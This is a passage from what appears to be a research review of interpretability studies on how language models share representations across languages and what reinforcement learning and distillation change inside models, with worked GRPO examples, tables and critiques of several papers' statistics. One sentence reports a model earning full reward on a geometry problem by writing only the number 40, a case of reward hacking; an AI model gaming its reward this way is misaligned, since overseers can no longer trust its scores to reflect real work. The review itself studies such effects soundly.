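The two studies may still be compatible. EuroLLM trained on 4 trillion tokens, so evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 150 billion tokens apart. A short language-specific phase could end before the first checkpoint. EuroLLM's training text also included many translations, which may speed up early sharing. A patch can also succeed when the model still has language-specific neurons, because patching tests only whether shared information is enough to produce the word.

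Riemenschneider and Frank propose that limited capacity forces a model to compress its languages into common representations. If so, larger models should share less, other things being equal, because they have more capacity. Karne's results suggest that they share more. If sharing does grow with size, something other than limited capacity must be driving it.

### Whether a skill learned in one language carries over

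A model could represent "small" with one feature and still have separate rules for using it in French and Chinese. The operation swap in Haiku is evidence against this for antonyms. For harder tasks, the evidence comes mostly from test scores and gives less support for shared rules.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) compares 24 models on the same questions in English and in their original languages. Larger open models answered more questions correctly. Their estimated disadvantage outside English was also smaller, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On questions about a particular region, the share that a model got right in English but wrong in the original language ranged from 9.3 to 57.5 per cent.

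In those cases the model can produce the answer, but often not when asked in the other language. The failure could lie in reading the question or writing the answer, while the processing in between works. Harrasse and colleagues found some support for this in their small models. The models' tokenizer often split Arabic words into fragments, which the first layers had to reassemble, and late features for writing in languages other than English were weak. When the researchers trained a model further on one language, the late layers changed most. De Varda and colleagues' results on sums in Spanish and Italian number words may have a similar explanation.

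Training a skill in more languages gives a more direct test. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports such experiments on mathematical reasoning and API calling (writing commands for other software). As the number of training languages rose, accuracy generally improved in languages with little training text and levelled off in well-resourced ones. If the skill had carried over completely from the first language, adding more languages should have helped little. But the added training also gave the model practice in reading and writing those languages, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean that it learned the skill again in each. Teaching models of several sizes an invented rule only in French, then testing them on it in English, would largely avoid this problem because the models would already be fluent in English.

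Size has a clearer effect during pretraining. *ATLAS* (2025) measures how much training on one language helps or harms another. As models get larger, the benefit between languages that help each other grows modestly, and the harm between languages that interfere shrinks considerably. We would expect the benefit to grow if larger models share more across languages. The reduced harm is weaker evidence of sharing, because a larger model also has more room to keep two languages apart, as Huang and colleagues' experiment with rare tasks suggests.

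## Comparing a model's internals before and after reasoning training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on problems with known answers, and its scores can rise steeply. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) measured a rise from 61 to 96 per cent on competition mathematics in a 32-billion-parameter model (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*). Consolidation could produce such a gain, because the same reward applies to every problem and a procedure that helps with many problems is rewarded more often than a narrow rule. But much smaller changes could also raise the score, so researchers have to compare the trained model's internals with the base model's to tell which happened.

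### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions. Solution i earns a reward Rᵢ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage is

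Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes every token in the two right solutions more likely and every token in the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. To limit the change, the algorithm removes the incentive to move a token's probability past a set amount in one update, and it applies a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

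If all eight solutions are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so rare successes have a large effect. The reward also doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a model that answered a geometry problem by writing only the number 40 and earned full reward.

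In distillation, a smaller model learns to predict worked solutions written by a stronger model, the teacher, token by token, much as in pretraining. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way, using solutions from its reasoning model R1. The teacher's solutions can include steps that the smaller model would practically never take by itself, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model already sometimes produces. Results from distilled models are therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning, although papers often discuss both as "reasoning training".

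### What the training might change

There are three main hypotheses about where the gain comes from, and they make different predictions:

- *Training builds new mechanisms.* The trained model should have parts that do work nothing in the base model did. Ablating them should remove the gain, and steering the base model should not reproduce it.
- *Training teaches the model when to use mechanisms it already has.* The base model can check a result or abandon a bad approach, but rarely does so at the right moment. If researchers supply the timing from outside, the base model's scores should rise.
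- *Training reweights surface habits.* The model mostly learns to lay out its work and present its answer differently. The changes should be concentrated near the output, and much of the gain should disappear when a grader ignores presentation.

Consolidation fits best with new mechanisms forming during reasoning training. It could also occur if an existing general mechanism took over problems that the model used to solve with narrow rules, but that mechanism would then have come from pretraining.

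### A backtracking signal in the base model

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, write "Wait" and try something else. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the source of this backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran both models on the same solutions, all written by the distilled model, and computed a vector from each:

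v = (average activation shortly before the model backtracks) − (average activation overall).

The activations came from layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the preceding sentence.

The two vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones). When Ward and colleagues added the base model's vector to the distilled model's activations, the distilled model wrote "wait" and "hmm" far more often. The base model's vector worked about as well as the distilled model's own, and its effect did not come from directly raising the score of "wait". But neither vector made the base model backtrack.

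Ward and colleagues emphasise that training reused an existing representation. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar for the J-space, which later training altered but did not create. But something in Ward and colleagues' distilled model turns the existing signal into backtracking, and the base model lacks this connection. Their result therefore supports a mixture of old and new machinery.

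The direction also only partly explains backtracking. It is active in most of the text, including many places where the model does not backtrack, and Ward and colleagues suspect that several such signals work together. They studied only one model, which was distilled, so the missing connection may have come from imitating a teacher model.

### Supplying the timing from outside

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether controlling when a base model uses each kind of reasoning step is enough to make it reason like a trained model. For nine pairs of base and trained models, they used a very small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in each trained model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they then trained a vector that pushes the base model towards continuing as the trained model would.

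They combined the two models into a hybrid, which writes a solution as follows:

1. Both models predict the next token of the same text.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the trained model's activations indicate which kind of step should come next. The hybrid adds the vector for that step to the base model's activations and lets the base model write the token.

Venhoff and colleagues call the choice of when to take each step a "heuristic", although it applies to every problem and is not a narrow rule. They measured the hybrid's success as

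share of the gain recovered = (hybrid − base) / (trained − base).

One base model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 51.9 per cent of grade-school word problems, its hybrid solved 68.1 per cent, and the trained model solved 74.7 per cent. The hybrid therefore recovered 71 per cent of the gap between the base and trained models (16.2 of 22.8 percentage points).

| Trained model | Training | Recovered, word problems | Recovered, competition problems |
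|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83% | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 88% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | −3% | 6% |
| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | −3% | 1% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 22% | 18% |
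| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% |

When a third test set is included, recovery averages 76 per cent for the models trained only by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11 per cent for distilled models, but its results give that average only if QwQ-32B is counted as distilled. The four purely distilled models average 8.5 per cent.

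The fairest comparison is at 32 billion parameters, where the reinforcement-learning and distilled models share a base model and score almost the same on competition problems (96 and 98 per cent). The hybrid reached 82 per cent with the reinforcement-learning model and 66 per cent with the distilled one. The comparison is much less even at 1.5 billion parameters, because the two trained models have different base models and score 59 and 93 per cent.

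In control experiments on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent, and replacing the steering vectors with random directions made the base model worse. The hybrids for models trained only by reinforcement learning steered just 5 to 12 per cent of tokens.

This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing, but "timing" is broad here. In the hybrid, the trained model processes every token, determines where to intervene and selects the kind of step. It also has to detect when a calculation has gone wrong, which may be most of the skill of correcting it. A high recovery score therefore shows that the base model can carry out the steps when prompted, but learning when to take them may still be a large change.

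For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid recovered only 50 to 60 per cent of the gain on competition problems. This shortfall is obscured in the averages, and the timing hypothesis does not explain it. The rest of the gain may come from new mechanisms, or from steps that a handful of vectors cannot express. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity for the distilled models, whose low scores could come from poor vectors.

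### New attention heads and a 30-question exam

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, argue most directly that reasoning training creates new mechanisms. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for competition mathematics in models before and after training. They called an attention head emergent if it belonged to the trained model's circuit but not to the original's.

In the distilled models, about two-thirds of the original heads and all of the original MLP blocks remained in the circuit, and many new heads joined them. Park and colleagues also trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. When it was trained on worked solutions, new heads joined the circuit, about half of them within 100 steps, and most stayed. Under GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and few remained at the end. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mostly re-optimises existing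 pathways, which implies that the new components come mainly from training on worked solutions.

A head that appears in a circuit only after training may just have moved from slightly below the method's cut-off to slightly above it. The pairs of prompts also contrasted a reasoning model's typical opening, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with the original model's more formal one, so some of the heads may only be responding to style. For the distilled models, the "original" was a version of Qwen2.5-Math already trained to follow instructions. The distilled models share a base model with that version but were not trained from it.

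Ablation should show whether the emergent heads matter. Park and colleagues switched off between five and ten heads at a time in two distilled models and gave them the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics exam, and problems from an easier competition, AMC:

| Heads switched off | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | 1.5B: AIME 2025 | 1.5B: AMC | 7B: AIME 2024 | 7B: AIME 2025 | 7B: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
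| None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 66.2% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 81.9% |
| Emergent heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 59.0% | 53.3% | 46.6% | 78.3% |
| Heads found only in the original's circuit | 30.0% | 23.3% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 43.3% | 83.1% |
| Heads for trivia questions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 79.5% |

Park and colleagues cite the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent as evidence that the emergent heads support reasoning. Each AIME has 30 questions, so the model went from nine right answers to eight. The models sample their answers with some randomness, so two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much. The drop on the 2025 exam was larger, from eight to five, but on AMC the smaller model's score fell more when the researchers switched off the original model's heads than the emergent ones.

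In the larger model, switching off the emergent heads raised the 2024 score from 12 correct answers to 16. Switching off the trivia heads raised it to 15, so the exam is probably too short to measure what any of these heads do. In the smaller model, switching off the trivia heads reduced every score to zero, so losing a few heads can evidently disable a small model even if those heads have nothing to do with reasoning.

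In the model that Park and colleagues trained on worked solutions, switching off about ten emergent heads brought scores close to zero. But the training had already made this model worse overall, causing more new mistakes than newly solved problems. Without a comparison to switching off equally important older heads, the drop in scores doesn't show that the new heads contain a reasoning mechanism.

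The heads that emerged under GRPO are no easier to interpret. In the model before GRPO training, amplifying one group of these heads by 30 per cent raised the score on a set of mathematics problems from 56 to 60 per cent, and halving their activity raised it to 63 per cent. If the heads carried out a useful procedure, we would expect at least one of these changes to lower the score.

Park and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without written reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised its 2024 AIME score from 30 to 80 per cent, but they found no heads that only the reasoning mode used. The circuit without reasoning was larger and contained most of the same heads. In that model, written reasoning appears to give existing mechanisms more steps to work with.

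### More new features, worse results

The sample-difficulty study looked for new features rather than new heads. It sorted training problems into easy, medium and hard groups, depending on whether the original model solved them in all, some or none of eight attempts. It then trained models with GRPO on each group and tracked the features of one fixed sparse autoencoder during training.

The researchers scored each feature by how strongly and broadly it responded to a list of words associated with reasoning, compared with its response to other text. They counted a feature as new to a difficulty level if its score rose strongly during training on problems of that difficulty but not during training on the other two levels. By this definition, training produced 5 new features on easy problems, 4 on medium problems, and 35 on hard problems.

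The model trained on hard problems nevertheless did worst, scoring 65.0 per cent on a standard set of competition problems and 15.8 per cent on a set of science and mathematics questions. A model trained on all the data scored 72.2 and 25.4 per cent. Many of the features that training on hard problems strengthened responded to surface details such as mathematical subscripts and the letters in geometry diagrams, while features linked to reasoning often weakened. If a model almost never solves a problem, its rare successes are more likely to be lucky guesses or shortcuts, and GRPO gives those successes large advantages.

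The number of new features is therefore a poor measure of improved reasoning. These features are also new only in a weak sense, because they could already have been active in the base model in other contexts. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the final checkpoint of the model trained on all the data, then tracked changes in how strongly its features were associated with reasoning words.

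*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also uses the reasoning features during training, to help choose which tokens and solutions to reinforce. It reports that this method had the best average result, including a rise on the 2024 AIME from 10.0 to 16.7 per cent. That is two more correct answers out of 30, and the score on the larger set of competition problems did not improve.

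### Reorganised dynamics from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters

A model could keep its old parts but use them in a different order. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, argue that reasoning training reorganises a model's internal dynamics as a whole. They recorded the activations at the end of each sentence in a solution, compressed them into a short vector z, and fitted a model in which z moves from one sentence to the next according to one of several hidden states:

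z_next = A_s × z + b_s + noise.

Each state s has its own matrix A_s and shift b_s, and a table gives the probability of moving from one state to another. One state might cover setting up a problem and another carrying out calculations. The researchers fitted this model separately to four base models and their reasoning versions.

| Pair | States in effective use | Chance of staying in a state | Distance from random switching |
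|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Llama, 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 and QwQ, 32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

Harrasse and colleagues rely most on the last column, which rises clearly in three pairs and slightly in the fourth. However, its values follow almost entirely from the other two columns. If a model has K states, stays in its current one with probability p and otherwise moves to each of the rest about equally often, the distance from random switching is p − 1/K. For the Llama base model this gives 0.70 − 1/4.60 = 0.48, which is the reported figure. The formula matches all eight values in the column to within 0.02. The rise therefore reflects different changes in different pairs. The number of states increases in the two smaller Qwen pairs,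 stays become longer in the Llama pair, and neither changes much at 32 billion parameters.

The comparison also uses text that each model wrote itself. Distilled models write long solutions in which they plan, calculate, doubt and check, and an analysis of such text would probably find more states even if the mechanisms had not changed. Harrasse and colleagues still found the difference when they kept only the problems that both models solved, but the models' solutions were still worded differently. Running both models on the same text, as Ward and colleagues did, would remove this problem.

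In a causal test, Harrasse and colleagues steered base models towards the reasoning models' pattern of transitions, and the base models solved some problems that they had consistently failed. This suggests that the states are connected to performance in some way. But the same result would be expected if the base models already had the necessary mechanisms, so it supports the timing hypothesis at least as much as the idea that training adds new mechanisms. The study also can't show what reinforcement learning does by itself, because three of the four reasoning models are distilled and the fourth, QwQ-32B, learned from worked solutions before its reinforcement learning.

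### Right answers in the wrong wrapper

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found much more superficial changes. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps and kept 13 checkpoints. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints, so that each of its 12,288 features meant the same thing throughout. They then measured how much each feature's average activity changed.

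Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest changes were in the late layers. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of new steps and the markers around formulas. Those that weakened responded to the things and units named in the problem and to connecting phrases.

Training rewarded the model only if it gave the right answer in a required format, such as inside a pair of answer tags. In one example, the original model worked out the correct answer, 7, but left off the tags, while the trained model did nearly the same arithmetic and added them. Du and colleagues therefore graded every solution twice. The strict grade required the right answer in the required format, and the lenient grade required only the right answer.

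| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Used the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before training, with the strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Strict accuracy more than tripled, but lenient accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. Adding the strengthened features to the untrained model reproduced the whole effect. Someone who saw only the strict scores could easily have concluded that the model had learned to reason.

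Du and colleagues found that reinforcement learning taught the model formatting first, with about 86 per cent of the growth in features complete within 50 steps. Accuracy improved more slowly, with lenient accuracy rising from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent when they trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Studies of short training runs are therefore biased towards finding surface habits.

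The paper also identifies a small set of features that matter for arithmetic itself. Switching these features off in the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on word problems from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, while switching off a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. However, adding the arithmetic features to the untrained model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had gained in that comparison, so turning them on is not enough to reproduce the full gain. The arithmetic features are also active in the untrained model, but their activity fades as the model writes, whereas it continues in the trained model. This fits the idea that training changes when and for how long a model uses an existing mechanism.

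A comparison with prompting supports the same conclusion, at least for easy problems. Before reinforcement learning, one model got 39.6 per cent of word problems right. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised this to 74.8 per cent, close to the 76.0 per cent it got after reinforcement learning without examples. On competition problems, the examples raised its score from 36.0 to 45.2 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4 per cent. Better elicitation could account for nearly all of the gain on the easy set, but probably not on the hard one.

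The feature analysis has limitations that favour the surface hypothesis. Du and colleagues measured the changes at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to write its solution. Their main analysis used the last of the model's 28 layers, where one would expect features about what to write next. The autoencoder also did not explain about half of the variance in the activations, and a new mechanism could be in that half.

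### Learning tic-tac-toe

It is hard to say which concepts a good solver of ordinary mathematics problems should represent. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, avoided this difficulty by using GRPO to train three models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to play tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, and a program can compute the best moves in each.

The trained models chose a best move in 27 to 76 per cent of positions. Before training, they did so in only 0.4 to 8.0 per cent, even when the researchers forced them to use the required answer format. Format therefore explains little of the gain here, unlike in the experiment by Du and colleagues.

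Nagar and Tan then looked at how the best model arranged the positions internally. In a middle layer, training made the model separate positions by stage of the game much more strongly (a measure of separation between groups rose from 274 to 2,330). Separation by strategic situation, such as having to block a winning move, remained much weaker, rising from 82 to 194. Separation by symmetry, which groups boards that are rotations or reflections of each other, fell from 26 to 12. The model also did not play as if it had learned those symmetries, since it chose corresponding moves on corresponding boards only a little over half the time.

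A concept that becomes more prominent after training may already have been present before it. Simple classifiers could already identify the stage of the game perfectly from the base model's activations. They identified strategic situations less accurately, and training hardly changed that. Nagar and Tan conclude that reinforcement learning neither adds nor removes information about these concepts, but makes the model rely more on what the prompt already states.

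Nagar and Tan's own patching experiment casts doubt on the second half of that conclusion. They took 100 pairs of nearly identical boards with different best moves and copied activations from one board to the other at the position where the model gives its answer. When they patched layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching. Patching the middle layers had no effect. The change they saw in those layers therefore doesn't seem to determine the move, and the cause of the large gain in playing strength remains unknown. They also read the activations before the model wrote its reasoning, so they would have missed any strategic concept that forms while it writes.

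### Whether several skills merge

Apart from the hybrids of Venhoff and colleagues, the experiments that isolate reinforcement learning mostly use models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Training lasts from 58 steps in the sample-difficulty study to about 2,600 in the longest run by Du and colleagues, and it covers mathematics or a single board game. Small models have little spare capacity for new mechanisms, short runs leave little time to form them, and training on one subject does little to favor mechanisms shared across subjects. Finding few new mechanisms in these experiments is therefore weak evidence about a large model trained for much longer on mathematics, programming and science together. Du and colleagues also found similar formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their causal tests on those models were inconclusive.

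The base model matters too. In the hybrid experiment, all four models trained only by reinforcement learning come from the Qwen2.5 family, which was already fairly good at mathematics. When Park and colleagues applied GRPO to Llama-3.2-1B, a weaker base model, the circuit gained many more heads after 500 steps, spread over the early and middle layers. They offer this only as a correlation, but it suggests that reinforcement learning mainly reuses existing mechanisms when the base model has suitable ones, and may build more new ones when it does not.

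None of these studies shows several skills merging. That would require two skills that depend on separate mechanisms in the base model and on a shared one after training, and nobody in these studies traced two skills that way. Two results come close. In one, Venhoff and colleagues' vectors each produce one kind of reasoning step across many different problems, so the steps look like general mechanisms. But the vectors work in the base model, so any sharing they reveal existed before reinforcement learning began.

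The arithmetic features that Du and colleagues found also matter for more than one test, since the model does worse on both word problems and competition problems without them. The features are active during logic puzzles too, but the model solved those just as well with the features switched off, so this activity may not indicate a broader reasoning mechanism.

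## Testing whether reasoning training carries over to other tasks

If training on mathematics strengthens a mechanism that other subjects also use, a model's scores in those subjects should rise even without training on them. If it only improves rules for particular kinds of mathematics problem, those scores should stay about the same. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model.

Neither result is conclusive by itself. Gains on other tasks could also come from a general habit, such as checking one's work. And a model trained on mathematics may get no better at chemistry just because it lacks the chemical facts.

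### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models on three groups of benchmarks: mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine) and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For each group, they calculated the average relative gain over the base model:

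gain = average of (trained score − base score) / base score

transferability index = 100 × (gain on the other group) / (gain on mathematics)

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50 per cent and its science scores by 10 per cent, the index is 20. A negative index means the model got worse outside mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning had higher indices than models fine-tuned on worked solutions, which often got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning.

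These models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also used each method to train Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One version learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model, and the other was trained using GRPO with a reward for correct answers.

| Test | Base model | Imitating solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
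| Science questions | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

The reinforcement-learning version beat the base model on all 12 tests, including the five not shown here. But the index exaggerates how much the training carried over to other reasoning. Because it divides by the base score, the planning test counts as a gain of 511 per cent, against 7 to 37 per cent for the other three. The paper reports indices of 80 for reinforcement learning and 69 for imitation, although the indices calculated from its scores are 84 and 86. Without the planning test, the indices would be about 15 and 0, so reinforcement learning still does better, but the transfer is modest.

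Some of reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation probably comes from not damaging the model's other skills. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the model trained by reinforcement learning departed from the base model's preferred word at 14 points, while the model trained by imitation did so at 158. A model that changes so little will keep most of its other skills, whether or not they share a mechanism with mathematics. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves a more balanced mix of skills than imitation, but that gains outside mathematics remain limited.

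Transfer also depends on which subject is trained and which is tested. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on one of four subjects at a time: mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by about 20 points whichever subject was used for training. Logic and puzzles improved mainly with training on those subjects, and science was in between. If all four kinds of training strengthened one shared mechanism, we would expect each to improve results in all four subjects. A simpler explanation is that pretraining had already given this model a lot of mathematical ability, which almost any reasoning practice could bring out.

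A teacher model can produce similar results. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) examines on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model guides it token by token. Training on programming or science questions generally improved the student's mathematics, and the choice of teacher could matter more than the subject of the questions. Gains in an untrained subject are therefore poor evidence of a shared mechanism if the teacher knows that subject.

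### Success within k attempts

Higher scores don't show whether training created an ability or made an existing one more reliable. To find out, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Researchers estimate this probability for each problem and average the results.

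Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of attempts, and training raises the rate to 60 per cent on one problem but lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2 to 30 per cent, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts falls from 87 to 50 per cent.

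Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on competition problems that they had kept out of training:

| Training steps | Solved at one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
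| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Given many attempts at each problem, a trained version of the same base model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. The base model solved all of those and four more. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning brings out what the base model can already do. They also found that the base model assigns a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. A distilled model, by contrast, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they allowed.

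The base model could have guessed some answers correctly, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. To check this, Yue and colleagues read its successful solutions to the problems it rarely solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found valid reasoning for five out of six problems. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

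These results are stronger evidence about where abilities come from than about consolidation. A base model could have one general procedure that it uses successfully only 2 per cent of the time, and training could make that procedure reliable. The results would look the same if training had sharpened hundreds of separate rules instead. If Yue and colleagues are right, any general mechanism that the trained models use comes from pretraining, which fits the finding of Venhoff and colleagues that a base model can carry out many reasoning steps if something else controls when it uses each one.

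### New solutions that the average hides

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. Reinforcement learning often samples eight solutions per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost 1. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower pass@256 on other problems. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight solutions had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

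They also found that ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, although it made more problems unsolvable. Some of these changes could be due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a problem can seem to become solvable without any change in the model.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability before applying GRPO, to help GRPO learn from problems where every sampled solution fails. After three such rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points higher than in the five base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the new ability may have come from the teacher, as in distillation.

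Another reply is that most experiments stop too soon. NVIDIA's ProRL project (2025) reported that long training runs let a small model solve problems it previously could not. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA technical report, describes such a run on a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, using about 136,000 problems and 16,000 GPU-hours. The researchers periodically made the current model the new reference point for GRPO's distance penalty so that the penalty would not stall progress. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles. The training included both subjects, so these gains are not evidence of transfer.

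*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares a ProRL model with the model it started from. The ProRL model solved 48 questions that the original never solved, but failed on a larger number that the original had solved. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, it solved 28 per cent at one attempt, against 4 per cent for the original. Within 1,024 attempts, it solved 30 per cent, against 40 per cent for the original. The extra attempts raised the ProRL model's score by only two points, so its answers must have varied very little.

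*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and later widens it. But longer training alone does not seem to be enough to widen it. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, while accuracy at one attempt barely changed.

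### Learning a task from zero

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest counterexample to Yue and colleagues' conclusion. The researchers invented a small programming language for puzzles about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, so Qwen3-4B-Instruct could not have seen solutions during pretraining. The model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each, so ordinary GRPO had no successes to learn from. The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and later rewarded only complete solutions. The rate of complete solutions stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps, and then the model learned to solve nearly all the puzzles.

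This is hard to describe as making an existing ability more reliable. But the base model must have been able to do parts of the task, or it would have earned no partial credit to learn from. The same method never produced a complete solution on a harder family of puzzles.

The model also learned fairly specific skills. Practice on recognising patterns in the tape prepared it for puzzles about finding a sequence of colours, but practice on similarly difficult puzzles that treat the colours as binary digits did not. If the training had strengthened a general mechanism for solving puzzles, both kinds of practice should have helped.

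In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. Features such as gravity and a rotating box appeared in separate training problems. After training, the model solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined two features, up from almost none. It still solved almost none that required a different kind of solution, such as finding a starting position from which the motion repeats perfectly.

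### Combining known skills

Almost every subject involves using the result of one step in the next, so a procedure for combining steps could be a very general mechanism. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach such a procedure. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 text functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 collapses repeated letters and func_15 puts each letter in angled quotation marks, so func_15(func_16("aab")) gives «a»«b». They then trained the model on only some of the functions with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on combinations of the others.

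After training on single functions, the model solved about 90 per cent of single-function problems but almost none that combined three. Errors on individual functions were not the main cause, since applying three functions in turn with 90 per cent reliability would give a score of about 73 per cent (0.9³). Training that included pairs of functions raised accuracy on combinations of three from 5 to about 30 per cent, and on combinations of four from 1 to 15 per cent. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs never raised accuracy on combinations of three above 2.6 per cent.

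The trained model's advantage grew with more attempts. On combinations of five functions, the model led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite on ordinary benchmarks, where the base model usually already has some success.

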